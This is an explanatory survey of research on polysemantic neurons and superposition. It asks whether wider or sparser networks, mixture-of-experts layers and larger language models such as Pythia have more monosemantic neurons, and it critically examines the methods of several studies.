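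This network doesn't allow overlapping directions, so each extra dimension adds exactly one feature. It shows why extra width would go to rarer features, but not how much real networks share their neurons. In experiments with 32 tasks, wider networks did better on the rare tasks, and training the narrow networks for ten times as long didn't help.

Huang and colleagues also looked at how the narrow networks fail. They withheld a rare task for a long stretch of training and then presented many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. The narrow networks learned some of the task each time but lost it as training on the common tasks resumed, while the wide ones retained enough to build on the next time. Huang and colleagues call this overwriting of the rare task "gradient interference". It occurs between training updates, unlike the interference that occurs when features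 are read.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text that contained an artificial task. All but the smallest had the same number of layers, so the larger models were mainly wider. In one version, 100 randomly chosen tokens had a hidden order, and the models had to predict which of two tokens came first. In the other, they had to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. They also varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in each training batch to one in every ten batches.

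The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and could solve pairs they had never seen, so they weren't only memorising. The hidden order of the tokens was also easier to read from their internal activations. The overwriting decreased too. In the neurons most involved in the ordering task, the similarity between updates from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's value varied a lot from batch to batch.

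This is good evidence that larger models represent features that smaller ones lack. However, it comes from two artificial tasks, and Huang and colleagues did not test larger language models or much longer training. It also doesn't settle the second premise, because they didn't count features. The model with 4 billion parameters has more features than the one with 20 million, but it also has many more units, so its number of features per unit could be higher or lower.

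Sparse autoencoders come closer to counting a model's features. Each latent is supposed to stand for one feature, so a model with more features should need more latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that, with a fixed number of latents active at a time, a larger language model needed a larger autoencoder to reach the same squared error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly than it did for a smaller model. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) concludes that the number of latents must grow with the size of the model.

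This result has other possible explanations. A larger model's activations are longer lists of numbers, so the autoencoder has more to reconstruct with the same number of active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the width of the model, so a fixed number is a stricter limit for a wider model. An autoencoder can also split one feature into several latents, as Shi and colleagues point out. The growing number of latents is therefore compatible with a growing number of features, but it isn't a count of them and doesn't show whether features grow faster than width.

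### Whether training separates the features

The cleanest test of the third premise is to add neurons while keeping the features fixed. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) does this with a small network whose number of neurons can vary independently of its number of features. More neurons per layer made the network more monosemantic but required more compute. So training can use extra neurons to separate features, at least when no features are added.

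In the same experiments, the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, also mattered. When features were sparse, networks of the same size could reach more or less monosemantic solutions depending on the learning rate. The more monosemantic solutions had a slightly lower loss. A network may therefore have polysemantic neurons because training happened to find that solution, even when a more monosemantic one would work at least as well.

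The main evidence that width reduces overlap in large language models comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025). They began with a network like that of Elhage and colleagues, giving it 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing a training setting that shrinks or enlarges the weights.

With little overlap, the network represented only the most frequent features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. With a lot of overlap, it represented all the features, and its loss came from interference. This second loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for three very different distributions of feature frequency. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where an exponent of 1 means that doubling the width halves the loss.

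Features interfere with each other less in a wider space because their directions can overlap less. If many more than m directions spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m.

The wider networks also represented more features per dimension. Liu and colleagues distinguish features that the network represents strongly, with small overlaps, from weakly represented ones, which overlap more. In experiments with 1,000 features, a network of width m strongly represented around m²/2 of them. That gives about 50 at a width of 10 and 760 at a width of 39, or 5 and almost 20 per dimension. Interference between these features still fell with width.

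To see whether language models behave the same way, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They looked at the output head, the model's last table of weights, which has one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model compares its final activations with each row to compute how likely that token is to come next. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were noisy and the researchers didn't fit a curve to them.

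They did fit a curve to the models' loss on four collections of text. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on size, the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. The exponent measures how fast the predictions improve, not how fast overlap falls. The wider models were also deeper, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the benefit of depth follows a similar curve.

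The fall in overlap is weaker evidence for separation than it may seem, because random directions also overlap less in wider spaces. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. For 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, that is 0.00100, and the lowest average that any arrangement could achieve is 0.00098. On this measure, a model that separated its tokens as well as possible would barely differ from one that placed them at random. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps between strongly represented features in their toy networks were mostly more uniform than random ones, which suggests that training had arranged them, but the 1/m trend in language models would appear without any such arrangement.

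Falling overlap between features also doesn't mean that units share less. Suppose that every feature has a direction with equally large weights on all units, and that each weight is randomly positive or negative. Every unit then responds to every feature. The table compares three such layers:

| | 50,000 features, 1,000 units | 50,000 features, 4,000 units | 200,000 features, 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
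| Average squared overlap of two features | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Sum of squared overlaps per feature | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Features each unit responds to | 50,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |

From the first layer to the second, the overlap between features falls to a quarter and each feature can be read more accurately, but every unit is as polysemantic as before. In the third layer, the overlap between two features is the same as in the second, but each feature has four times as many others interfering with it. The total interference is therefore the same as in the first layer, and each unit responds to four times as many features. The second and third layers can't be told apart by the average overlap between pairs.

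Using tokens as features further limits the language-model result. A model's vocabulary doesn't grow just because the model is wider, so the number of features in this analysis stays about the same, and the analysis can't detect rarer features that a larger model may add. Tokens also aren't the features people usually hope to find in neurons, such as "is written in French", which can apply to thousands of tokens.

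The output head isn't a layer of neurons either. Its input comes from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a language model adds to. As with word embeddings, there is no particular reason for features to line up with the stream's individual coordinates. The neurons that people try to interpret are in the layers between the embeddings and the output head, where Liu and colleagues didn't measure overlap.

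Their results also give a reason to doubt that training would remove sharing even if it could. Among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had a lower loss. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can perform as well as larger ones.

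## Polysemantic neurons in networks with units to spare

A network can represent two features with the same neuron even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) calls this incidental polysemanticity because it results from chance conditions at the start of training, not from a shortage of neurons.

Training begins with random weights, so one neuron will by chance respond to dogs slightly more than the others do. Training can strengthen that response until the neuron detects dogs. If the same neuron also happens to respond most to aeroplanes, it may end up detecting both.

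This requires something that pushes each feature onto a single neuron instead of leaving it spread over many. In the toy model of *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, a penalty on the total size of the activations does this. The network resembles Elhage and colleagues' first network, except that it has at least as many neurons as features and receives only one feature at a time.

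Two main forces act on a feature's weights. One makes each weight grow in proportion to its size until the feature is fully represented. The other, the penalty, shrinks every weight by the same amount per unit of training time. Suppose growth is 10% of the weight per unit of time and the penalty is 0.01. A weight of 0.3 then grows by 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks by 0.005. As the feature gets closer to full representation, growth slows and more weights start to shrink, until only one is left.

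If two features end up on the same neuron, the signs of their weights determine whether training separates them. If the signs match, each feature is misread as the other, and training removes one or both from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the misreading is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and training does not separate the features. The neuron then stays polysemantic even if other neurons are unused.

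### How many features collide

Suppose that n features fall at random on m neurons. Wherever the first feature of a pair lands, the second has a 1/m chance of landing there too. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is n(n − 1)/2m, which matches the formula in *Incidental polysemanticity*. About half of these pairs have opposite signs and survive training. For 100 features, this gives:

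| Neurons | Colliding pairs | Polysemantic neurons after training | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025% |

In experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this pattern fairly closely. The formula predicts about 64 for the narrowest network and four for the widest.

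Width therefore helps, but removing every collision takes far more neurons than features. The expected number of colliding pairs falls below one only when m exceeds about n²/2, which is 50 million neurons for 10,000 features. Making most neurons monosemantic takes far fewer, since the share of polysemantic neurons falls a hundredfold each time the width grows tenfold.

That assumes the number of features stays the same. If it grows in proportion to the layer's width, the share of polysemantic neurons stays constant, at about a quarter with one feature per neuron and about 6% with one feature for every two neurons. So the second premise of the capacity argument, that widening a layer adds neurons faster than features, matters even when the layer has enough neurons for all its features.

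The toy model never presents two features together, so a shared neuron never causes an error. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features appeared together often enough and training lasted long enough. One of the researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely appear together in practice, but agreed that this would be good to test. Few modern networks use the toy model's penalty on activations, though Lecomte and colleagues show that random noise in the neurons can have the same effect. Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

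### The same network, trained differently

If polysemanticity depends on the course of training, a different training procedure might remove it without any extra neurons. Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their networks received 64 numbers, a fixed random mixture of 512 features, and were trained to recover the strength of each feature. Each feature was present in one input out of 64, so an input contained eight features on average.

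To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. They counted neurons that scored above 0.999 as monosemantic.

The learning rate strongly affected how many features each neuron responded to, but it barely changed the loss. In networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, low learning rates left many neurons responding to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were close to monosemantic.

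The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum of inputs. A negative bias keeps the neuron at zero until its input is strong enough, which filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every neuron with a bias of about −1. No neurons were active at first, so the researchers let the biases shrink slowly toward zero until training could begin. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate. On a harder task that involved computing absolute values, the networks also needed either a high learning rate or a slower change in the biases.

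Widening the networks kept adding monosemantic neurons, but the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked when there was one neuron per feature. The loss also improved little beyond that width. Longer training might have raised the monosemantic share in the widest networks. Starting with negative biases made the loss slightly worse in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly better in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons let a network handle a task for which it has too few neurons.

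Some polysemantic neurons remained whatever the learning rate. The networks that started with negative biases had 65 of them, about one for each number in the input. Networks with 32 input numbers had 33, and those with 128 had 130. These neurons mainly adjusted how confident the network was in its output, which involves responding to many features at once. On this task, at least, extra width or better training would probably not remove them.

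Increasing the frequency of features eventually made these networks more polysemantic, but it made Elhage and colleagues' networks less so. When an average input contained 128 features, hardly any neurons were monosemantic, probably because 64 numbers can't carry enough information to recover so many features exactly.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset the extra computation in wide layers by giving each neuron only a random selection of connections, but the loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better with the same amount of computation.

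### Fewer connections per neuron

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had more success by training an ordinary network first and then splitting its neurons. They copy each neuron and divide its inputs among the copies, so a neuron with 32 inputs might become two neurons with 16 inputs each. The copies' outgoing weights add to the total, so they set the smallest weights to zero until the network has as many nonzero weights as before. Then they continue training.

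In one experiment, the input was 32 true-or-false values in eight groups of four. The network had to answer yes if all four values in at least one group were true, and the researchers treated each group as a feature. An ordinary network with eight neurons was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when the inputs in each group stayed together and to 88.7% when the split was random.

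The ordinary network had eight neurons for eight features. A single neuron can detect a group if it has positive weights from the group's four inputs and a negative bias that only all four together can overcome. Yet the network formed clear detectors for only four of the eight groups. Kong and colleagues attribute this to features having to share neurons. Chance at the start of training may also have contributed, since the collision formula gives an average of 3.5 colliding pairs for a network of this size.

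Random splitting helps because two groups can only collide fully in a neuron that receives all eight of their inputs. If each input is equally likely to go to either copy, the chance that a particular copy receives all eight is 1/256. There are twice as many neurons as before, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. But random splitting can also break up a group. With only eight original neurons, there is more than a one-in-three chance that no copy receives all four of a group's inputs, which may explain the lower accuracy.

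After splitting, the features had more capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues define it, and the weights of different neurons were less similar in all but one setting. Part of this drop in similarity is automatic, because copies of the same neuron share no inputs, so their weights have zero similarity regardless of what they learn.

The benefits were largest when neurons were scarce and shrank as networks got wider. Kong and colleagues found the same with image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the benefits shrank much less if the number of classes increased along with the width. This fits the idea that the benefits depend on the number of features per neuron, although the number of classes is only a rough guide to the number of features.

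More neurons alone weren't enough. Networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when the copies could share inputs. An ordinary wider network doesn't restrict inputs this way, so these results don't show that widening a network would have the same effect. Kong and colleagues also tested only fairly small networks. For images, they measured accuracy and weight similarity, neither of which shows whether individual neurons became monosemantic.

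Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted connections much more severely in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over several units. This limit also works against misalignment between features and neurons, which extra width doesn't address. For example, writing the "French" and "dog" features into two neurons takes two nonzero weights if each feature has its own neuron, but four if the features are rotated by 45 degrees.

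To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues devised 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. They call this part a circuit and measure its size by its number of connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One of its neurons detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones.

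A small circuit can include polysemantic units, because a unit that does one thing in the task may do something unrelated elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues checked the units of the string-closing circuit on the rest of the training data, some were exactly monosemantic but others weren't. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of units and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable on their own, far more than in ordinary models.

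Among sparse models with the same number of layers, wider ones offered a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. When the number of nonzero weights also stayed the same, larger models had lower loss, smaller circuits and fewer connections per unit. Making a model sparser without enlarging it shrank its circuits but increased its loss.

These benefits have not yet carried over to large models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, because sparse models are so inefficient to train and run. The benefit of size appeared under a strict limit on connections, so it is weak evidence about ordinary large models, which have no such limit.

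### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models have far more neurons than they use at any one time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer is divided into blocks of neurons called experts, and a router selects a few of them to process each token.

Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. An ordinary layer computes all its neurons for every token, so a neuron reserved for German wastes computation on French text. Letting a second rare feature share that neuron makes better use of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model has less to gain from sharing, because its German neurons can be in an expert that the router skips for French text. If a network computed only its active neurons, it could replace a neuron shared by two rare features with two dedicated neurons and use almost no extra computation, because the two would rarely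 be active together. Real models can save only part of this computation, since they have to switch whole experts on and off.

Two studies bear on this prediction, one with toy models and one with real language models.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) used a version of Elhage and colleagues' first network with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They either kept the dimensions together or divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided network represented the most features per dimension, and the ratio fell towards one as the number of experts rose. The undivided network also had a lower loss, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

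This comparison doesn't quite match the prediction, which was about having more neurons for the same amount of computation. The divided networks had no extra dimensions and had less superposition because they represented fewer features. In other experiments, with two or three features, each expert was as wide as the undivided network. Features generally overlapped less in these experts, which also kept some features that the undivided network dropped.

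The trend with the number of experts may also come partly from the measure. To calculate features per dimension, Chaudhari and colleagues weight each expert by how much the router uses it, add up the results, and divide by the number of experts active at once. Dividing is correct if the weights add up to that number. But the paper describes the weights as averages of router outputs that add up to 1, in which case dividing makes the measure too low. The networks with 4, 10 and 20 experts had one, two and five active at once, so the error would grow with the number of experts. It would not affect the comparison between the undivided network and the one with four experts.

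Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little, whether or not they line up with neurons. The evidence about neurons comes from *The Expert Strikes Back*, in which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used sparse probes to compare mixture-of-experts and ordinary language models. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of LaTeX and computer code. For each concept, they started with 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained probes on between one and 64 neurons.

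Probes that used a single neuron were often almost perfect on experts but did poorly on ordinary models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Herbst and colleagues mostly compared models that use similar numbers of parameters per token, but they also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. Probes on OLMoE did much better, so its advantage can't come from having more parameters in total.

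The way Herbst and colleagues chose neurons favours the mixture-of-experts models, however. For each concept, they report the best layer of an ordinary model but the best expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts search covers many more candidates, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. This makes sense, because an expert computes nothing for other tokens, but it means the router has already done some of the sorting. It can also distort their F1 scores, which combine the proportion of examples that a probe finds with the proportion of its positive answers that are correct. A probe that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.67 if half the tokens are examples of the concept, but 0.95 if 90% are. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after routing, an expert that receives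 mostly examples of a concept will score well even if none of its neurons detects it.

Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons did better in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. This trend would follow from Elhage and colleagues' argument. But a model with more experts also has more candidate neurons to search, and a more selective router sorts tokens more finely, so the same trend could appear even if the neurons were equally polysemantic. Testing an ordinary model's neurons on the same subsets of tokens, with the same number of candidates, would show how much of the difference remains.

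## Model size and neurons in language models

Sparse probes can also compare ordinary language models of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues did this with seven Pythia models, which suit the purpose because they all trained on the same text, in the same order, for the same number of steps. The differences between them therefore come from size and chance, not from data. The larger models are generally both deeper and wider:

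| Parameters | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| 160 million | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| 410 million | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The researchers labelled text for more than 100 features in ten groups: natural language, programming language, document type, parts of speech, grammatical roles, word forms such as tense, plain-text properties such as capital letters, compound words, elements of LaTeX documents, and facts about people, such as occupation. For each feature and layer, they trained a probe on 256 neurons, kept the neurons with the largest weights, trained a new probe on those, and repeated this until one neuron was left. They measured each probe's F1 score on new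 text, took the score from each model's best layer, and averaged the scores within each group.

If a probe that uses very few neurons does nearly as well as one that uses many, the model represents the feature sparsely. (In the toy models, "sparsity" instead meant the probability that a feature is absent.) On average, representations became sparser as models grew. Representations of programming languages and facts about people followed this trend, but those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest plain-text features, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

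Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models learn features in order of how much they reduce the loss. Even the smallest Pythia model learns parts of speech, so increasing model size improves this little. A person's occupation is less useful for predicting text, and only a large enough model has a neuron dedicated to it. This fits the later finding by Huang and colleagues that wider networks learn rarer tasks.

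The larger models also have more neurons to search, the same advantage that the mixture-of-experts models had. This advantage is probably small, because it applies to every group, yet parts of speech and compound words hardly improved.

However, the probes provide little information about most neurons, because they pick out only one for each of 100 features, or about 0.02% of the neurons in the largest model. Even the selected neurons may also respond to other things. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either half in other combinations. They found many that did this almost perfectly, but like the "prime factors" neuron, these also responded to many unrelated fragments. Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample, because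 the three had different additional triggers. A model can therefore detect a compound word reliably using only highly polysemantic neurons.

### Feature splitting

A larger model can also replace one general neuron with several specific ones, which researchers call neuron splitting or feature splitting. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of tokens in capitals, which may be abbreviations, constants in Python code, or shouting in online messages. A small model might have one neuron for all of these tokens, while a large model might have a separate neuron for each use.

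Suppose 40% of capitalised tokens are abbreviations, 35% are constants and 25% are shouting. In the small model, a probe with one neuron detects capitalised tokens with an F1 of 1. The large model has a separate neuron for each use, and the best single one is the neuron for abbreviations. It makes no false detections but misses 60% of the capitalised tokens, so its F1 is 0.57. A probe needs all three neurons to reach 1. By this measure, the large model represents capital letters less sparsely, although its neurons are just as monosemantic and more specific.

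In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noticed several cases of splitting in language models with up to 64 layers, but didn't study them in detail. A neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model seemed to become separate neurons in a larger one for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". A neuron for tokens that look English but are German in context became neurons for individual words, such as the German "die".

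A single neuron can also score low because the feature is spread over several polysemantic neurons or is a combination of simpler features. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's sport, their gender and whether they are alive. A probe for living female footballers would need all three, even if each were monosemantic. Split neurons differ from both cases because normally only one of them is active at a time. To study splitting more directly, Gurnee and colleagues propose predicting the activation of a general neuron from the sum of a few specific ones. This would show whether the specific neurons together cover the same inputs as the general one.

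Splitting also matters for the overcrowding argument, because a wider layer that uses three neurons for capital letters instead of one has two fewer left to separate features that share a neuron. Its neurons can become more selective on average even if its polysemantic neurons don't change.

### The claim that monosemantic neurons diminish

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much a model depends on a single French neuron by fixing its activation at zero. This raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

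Building on results like these, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Learning from Emergence* that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that training should therefore suppress such neurons. When they switched off a French neuron in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the loss again rose less in the larger models.

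They also cite two papers as evidence that monosemantic neurons are "sparser" in larger models, but neither supports this. Gurnee and colleagues found that *representations* become sparser on average as models grow, meaning that a probe needs fewer neurons to detect a feature. If anything, this suggests the opposite. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer, so their results can't show how neurons change with model size.

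The experiment with French neurons measures how important a neuron is, not how many things it responds to. Wang and colleagues found that switching off the neuron seriously harmed the model's performance only on French text, and they describe the neurons they tested as typically monosemantic. If the larger model's neuron also served other functions, removing it should have harmed performance on other text as well.

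Another, simpler explanation for the smaller effect is that each neuron contributes a smaller part of a larger network's output. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, the effect on the loss fell by a factor of 40, and the number of neurons rose by nearly the same factor. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the effect could have shrunk this much without any change in polysemanticity.

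Redundancy could produce the same result. A large model may have several French neurons, or neurons for individual French words, so that it can still recognise French when one is missing. All of these neurons could be monosemantic. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off single neurons that responded to people's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, the model's ability to classify people by these properties also barely changed. They suggest redundancy as one possible reason, and another is that the model had already computed this information before those neurons became active. Switching off a growing number of French neurons together would test for redundancy. If each could stand in for the others, switching off the whole group should raise the loss by much more than the sum of the separate effects.

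*Learning Towards Emergence*, a later paper by Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), measured the trend more directly in six Pythia models. It scored a neuron on each input as the squared difference between the neuron's activation and its average activation, divided by the variance. For example, if a text is equally likely to be in any of nine languages, a neuron with activation 1 on English text and 0 on all other text scores 8 on English text and 1/8 on the rest.

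Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random neurons from each model and used three datasets with nine labels each: natural languages, programming languages and kinds of document. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average score, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the scores on inputs with that label to the scores on all inputs. The statistic is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Both the statistic and the average score for the best label generally fell as the models grew.

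Both trends could appear without any increase in polysemanticity. The statistic is 0.89 for the English neuron above, but only about 0.009 for a neuron that is active on 1% of English texts and on nothing else, because that neuron is inactive on the other 99% of English texts, just as it is on texts in other languages. A neuron for one English expression could therefore be monosemantic and still have a statistic close to zero. If large models have more neurons for narrow features, the statistic will fall.

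The average score is less affected by rarity, but it depends just as much on the labels. A neuron that detects music in all nine languages would have an average score of about 1 for each language, the same as a neuron whose activations are random. So the results suggest that a typical neuron in a larger Pythia model is less specialised for one of the nine languages, but they don't show that it responds to more unrelated things.

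The random sample also measures the share of specialised neurons, which can fall while their number rises. A model needs only a limited number of neurons to tell nine languages apart, so this share should eventually fall as the model grows, even if every other neuron is also monosemantic.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends heavily on the datasets. They attribute the smallest model's abnormal results on programming languages partly to poor probes. Of the 37 neurons that detected a programming language with an F1 above 0.9, 21 were for Python and none were for HTML or XML.

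### Whether suppressing them helps

If monosemantic neurons hold large models back, suppressing them should improve performance. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues suppressed these neurons while fine-tuning existing models. BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after they tuned the settings. Accuracy rose by at most 0.3 percentage points for image classifiers of three sizes.

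In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia models from scratch, for a tenth of the usual number of steps, with a penalty on the activations that had the highest scores. On three sets of questions without worked examples, accuracy rose by an average of 1.7% to 2.3% relative to normal training, depending on model size. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random activations during training, gave the same 1.7% improvement in the 410-million-parameter model. On an easier set of questions, the penalty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons.

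It is also doubtful that the penalty acted on neurons. Wang and colleagues applied it to the output of whole transformer blocks, which is the residual stream. They count 5,242,880 "neurons" in a layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but each layer has 10,240. Their count equals the width of the residual stream (2,560) multiplied by Pythia's context length (2,048 tokens), so it appears to count each coordinate once per token. Penalising extreme values in the residual stream, whose coordinates needn't line up with features, may help training for reasons unrelated to monosemantic neurons.

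Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) dispute the original hypothesis in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. They find no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size, and they argue that within one model, more monosemanticity goes with better performance. They use "capacity" to mean performance, not the number of neurons or the share of a dimension that a feature receives.

Their comparison of sizes uses a measure that Gurnee and colleagues derived from an idealised network in which n features share two dimensions. To pick out one feature, a neuron needs a bias low enough to cancel the readings from its neighbours. The product of the bias and the length of the neuron's list of input weights should then be

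cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

The product is 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −6.5 for twelve, so a more negative product should indicate more superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found a striking difference between the early layers and the rest in every Pythia model, and they concluded that roughly the first quarter of layers use much more superposition.

Yan and colleagues note that the product doesn't change steadily with size. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion model, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion model. The two larger GPT-2 models they tested, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, are more monosemantic than the 355-million model, while GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion, is less monosemantic than all three. GPT-Neo comes from a different developer and had different training data,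 so it adds little to the comparison of sizes.

The product is an ambiguous measure of polysemanticity. In the toy networks of Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, the neurons with negative biases were the monosemantic ones. A strongly negative product may be a sign that a neuron's input is crowded, without being a sign that the neuron responds to several features. Yan and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence against a simple trend in the weights than against a trend in polysemanticity.

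To study the link with performance, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. In three GPT-2 models, it raised the weight-based measure in the early layers and lowered it in later ones. Llama models have no bias terms, so the researchers instead measured how much a layer's activations differ between inputs. These differences grew during preference training. When the researchers added a training term that encouraged less correlated activations, Llama-2-7B's score on a toxicity test rose from 44% to 56%.

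But the measure used for Llama can't detect whether features line up with neurons. It uses the angles between activations for different inputs. Rotation doesn't change these angles, so the measure would give the same result for the tidy and the rotated arrangements of "French" and "dog". Yan and colleagues show that more varied activations can accompany better performance, but they don't show that monosemantic neurons cause the improvement.

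### Explanations and human judgments

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested neurons without choosing features in advance. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

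The scores were lower for larger models. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of this and similar work, describes them as plummeting as the explained model grows. Using a more capable model to write the explanations, however, raised the scores.

Scores may fall because neurons in larger models are more polysemantic or, as OpenAI suggests, because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models tend to have more layers, so the average over all neurons can fall even if neurons at any given depth stay the same. For example, suppose neurons average 0.3 in the first 12 layers and 0.1 in later layers. A 12-layer model then averages 0.3, and a 48-layer model with equally wide layers averages 0.15. Comparing models layer by layer would remove this effect, although it isn't obvious which layer of a small model corresponds to which layer of a large one.

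OpenAI also notes that a neuron may represent a single concept that people have no word for, or one too complex for a short explanation. If such concepts are more common in larger models, explanation scores can fall even when the neurons are monosemantic.

Some evidence suggests that low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves, not only to weak explanations. In layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, neurons scored 0.147 on average. When Bills and colleagues searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain, the average rose to 0.718, according to the Bau Lab summary. So the layer contains directions that the method explains much better than most neurons, as one would expect if the layer's features are not aligned with neurons. However, the search selected directions for their high scores, so it doesn't show what share of the layer's features GPT-4 could explain.

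Human judgments show a different trend. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic compared ordinary transformers that had 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. For each of 60 neurons per model, an evaluator had one to two minutes to look at around 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron. The evaluator marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The evaluators were some of the researchers, but they didn't know which model a neuron came from.

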